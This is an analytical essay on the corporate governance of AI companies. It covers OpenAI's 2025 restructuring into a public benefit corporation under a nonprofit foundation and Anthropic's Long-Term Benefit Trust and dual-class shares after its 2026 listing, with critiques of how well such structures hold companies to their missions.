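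In April 2025, the open letter Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan. Its signatories worried most that the attorneys general would lose their power to enforce the mission. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and mission, and they would usually want more profit. The signatories also asked why nonprofit control and the profit caps had become obstacles by 2024, after Altman told Congress in May 2023 that these safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

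On 5 May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the profit caps. It said a complicated cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean very little. A controlling shareholder normally elects the directors but doesn't manage the company, and the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests whoever elects them. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The letter therefore asked for the company's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to put the mission first.

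### What OpenAI kept and gave up

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
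| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | None | Appoints and removes directors, can halt a model's release |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Majority of directors independent | Yes | No requirement | Yes |

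The nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Microsoft holds 27% of the company and the remaining investors and employees hold 47%, according to the University of Western Australia article. If every share carries an equal vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supports would take about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation doesn't own, which is impossible without Microsoft's support.

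The Foundation exercises its power over the technology mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safety measures and stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission. The attorneys general also won regular meetings with senior executives and 21 days' notice of any deal that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine such a deal. This should help with the staff shortages that make their offices weak supervisors of charities.

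It is harder to judge whether the public got a fair price for giving up the profits above the cap. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at around $5 trillion even if it issued no new stock. OpenAI has not disclosed how many more shares the Foundation would receive, or the details of the old caps. Not For Private Gain also fears that the tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

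OpenAI argues that the deal positions the Foundation to become the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on diseases and on making society more resilient to AI. Even Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

The critics' main practical complaint is that the two boards were almost identical. In October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they would be supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for directors with both roles "it's hard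 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director without a seat on the corporation's board within a year, and in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He attends the corporation's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the condition about a month before the deadline.

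Dismissing the chief executive is ordinarily a matter for the corporation's board. If the events of November 2023 were repeated today, the directors would have to weigh the shareholders' interests as well as the mission, unless they treated his lack of candour as a safety issue. A lawyer warned Toner at the time about her duties if the company collapsed, and that argument would be somewhat stronger now.

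### A verdict about timing, and a critique of the new form

In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's lawsuit because he had filed it too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, but legal scholars writing in a University of Western Australia article expect an appeal court to consider little beyond whether he sued in time.

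The verdict also removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In May OpenAI was preparing to list at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. The agreement will last only if they are willing to refuse such requests.

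Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* argues that OpenAI's new safeguards create real friction but respond to the wrong events. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary companies that wanted to add a social purpose, and the law protects their directors when they give up some profit for it. OpenAI began with a social purpose and added profit later, so the same protection covers directors who give up some of the mission for money. Delaware companies can also excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which in Goldblatt's view are the decisions a mission-driven company most needs to police.

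A committee that can stop a release helps when the danger comes from a release, but Goldblatt is more worried about commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint, executives who act without asking the board, and governments that no company can resist. He tests this against the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI, which has more elaborate safeguards, did not visibly do so. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. He may be right, but one dispute involving two companies isn't enough to separate the effect of a leader's convictions from that of the board and owners who let him act on them.

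### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before OpenAI became one, but did not consider this sufficient because, it explained, the form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that earns no profit but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four out of seven.

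Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes another special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in that company. The trust's share has no expiry date.

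Outside investors seem to have lost a power in the process. When the trust was new, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reported that, as a safeguard for investors, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter, the critics of self-appointed guardians, preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because of this safeguard. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold a separate class of stock that votes only on certain matters. On general votes, outside investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders.

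The trust's majority on the board has also been less secure than it sounds. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from early October, loops (2026) counted only three directors chosen by the trust, because its fourth seat was empty. The board could therefore split three to three, and under the rules before the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei would break the tie.

### What to ask before founding or funding such a company

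In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, sets two tests for structures of this kind. They must change what the company does, and they must not drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss doubts that OpenAI's or Anthropic's original design passes either test. Anthropic's listing is some evidence against him on the second, because the company expected to keep about $117 billion from investors it gave almost no say. But most start-ups have far less bargaining power, and Weiss's claim is mainly about them.

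He also thinks profit caps do little to restrain investors. A large technology company may care more about early access to the models, or about selling computing power to the start-up, than about the return on its shares. A cap can also make investors less patient, because they bear the cost of slower, safer work but gain less if it pays off years later. This effect should be weak when returns are far from reaching the cap, as they were for OpenAI's first investors. If Weiss is right, ending the caps may have cost the public a lot of money without making OpenAI's investors much less cautious.

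A founder or investor should find out who can remove the guardians, including those at the top. The directors of OpenAI's Foundation still answer to hardly anyone but the attorneys general. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Giving the founders a way to overrule the trustees limits that gamble, but it weakens the trustees in the disputes they exist for.

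OpenAI's old directors depended for information on a chief executive they no longer believed. The Foundation now has the right to see the corporation's research and models and speak to its employees. Not For Private Gain points out that part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees alone, and calls for the safety committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. The Sarbanes-Oxley results of Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues come from ordinary listed companies, but they give some reason to value this kind of routine access over emergency powers.

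Access is of limited use to people who can't interpret what they see. Weiss distinguishes directors who neglect safety because they want profit from directors who fail to notice a danger. Independence helps with the first problem but may worsen the second, since founders usually understand the technology better than outsiders do. Anthropic's four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

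The guardians also need to know, before a crisis, which decisions they can block. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Foundation's committee can intervene. But the duty to put the mission first doesn't clearly extend to other important choices, such as lobbying. Anthropic's trustees can't veto a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule leaving release decisions to the board either. A founder could avoid some of this doubt by listing the decisions that need the guardians' consent, including releases, large supply contracts and deals with government customers.

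None of these powers helps much if using them would ruin the company. Weiss expects even guardians who care only about the public to give in, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the alternative is the company's failure. Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers too. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of it. Their shares carry no general voting rights, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

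Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year from October 2026. The money from its listing would cover that year's bill, so its directors could probably afford to delay a model for some months, though not for years. A smaller company could prepare for a pause by keeping a cash reserve and a second supplier.

Staff are harder to replace than suppliers. OpenAI's employees forced the board to give in by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic's employees could instead join the founders in a formal vote. That would be more orderly, but the trustees would still have to persuade the same people, many of whom own shares that could lose value in a delay.
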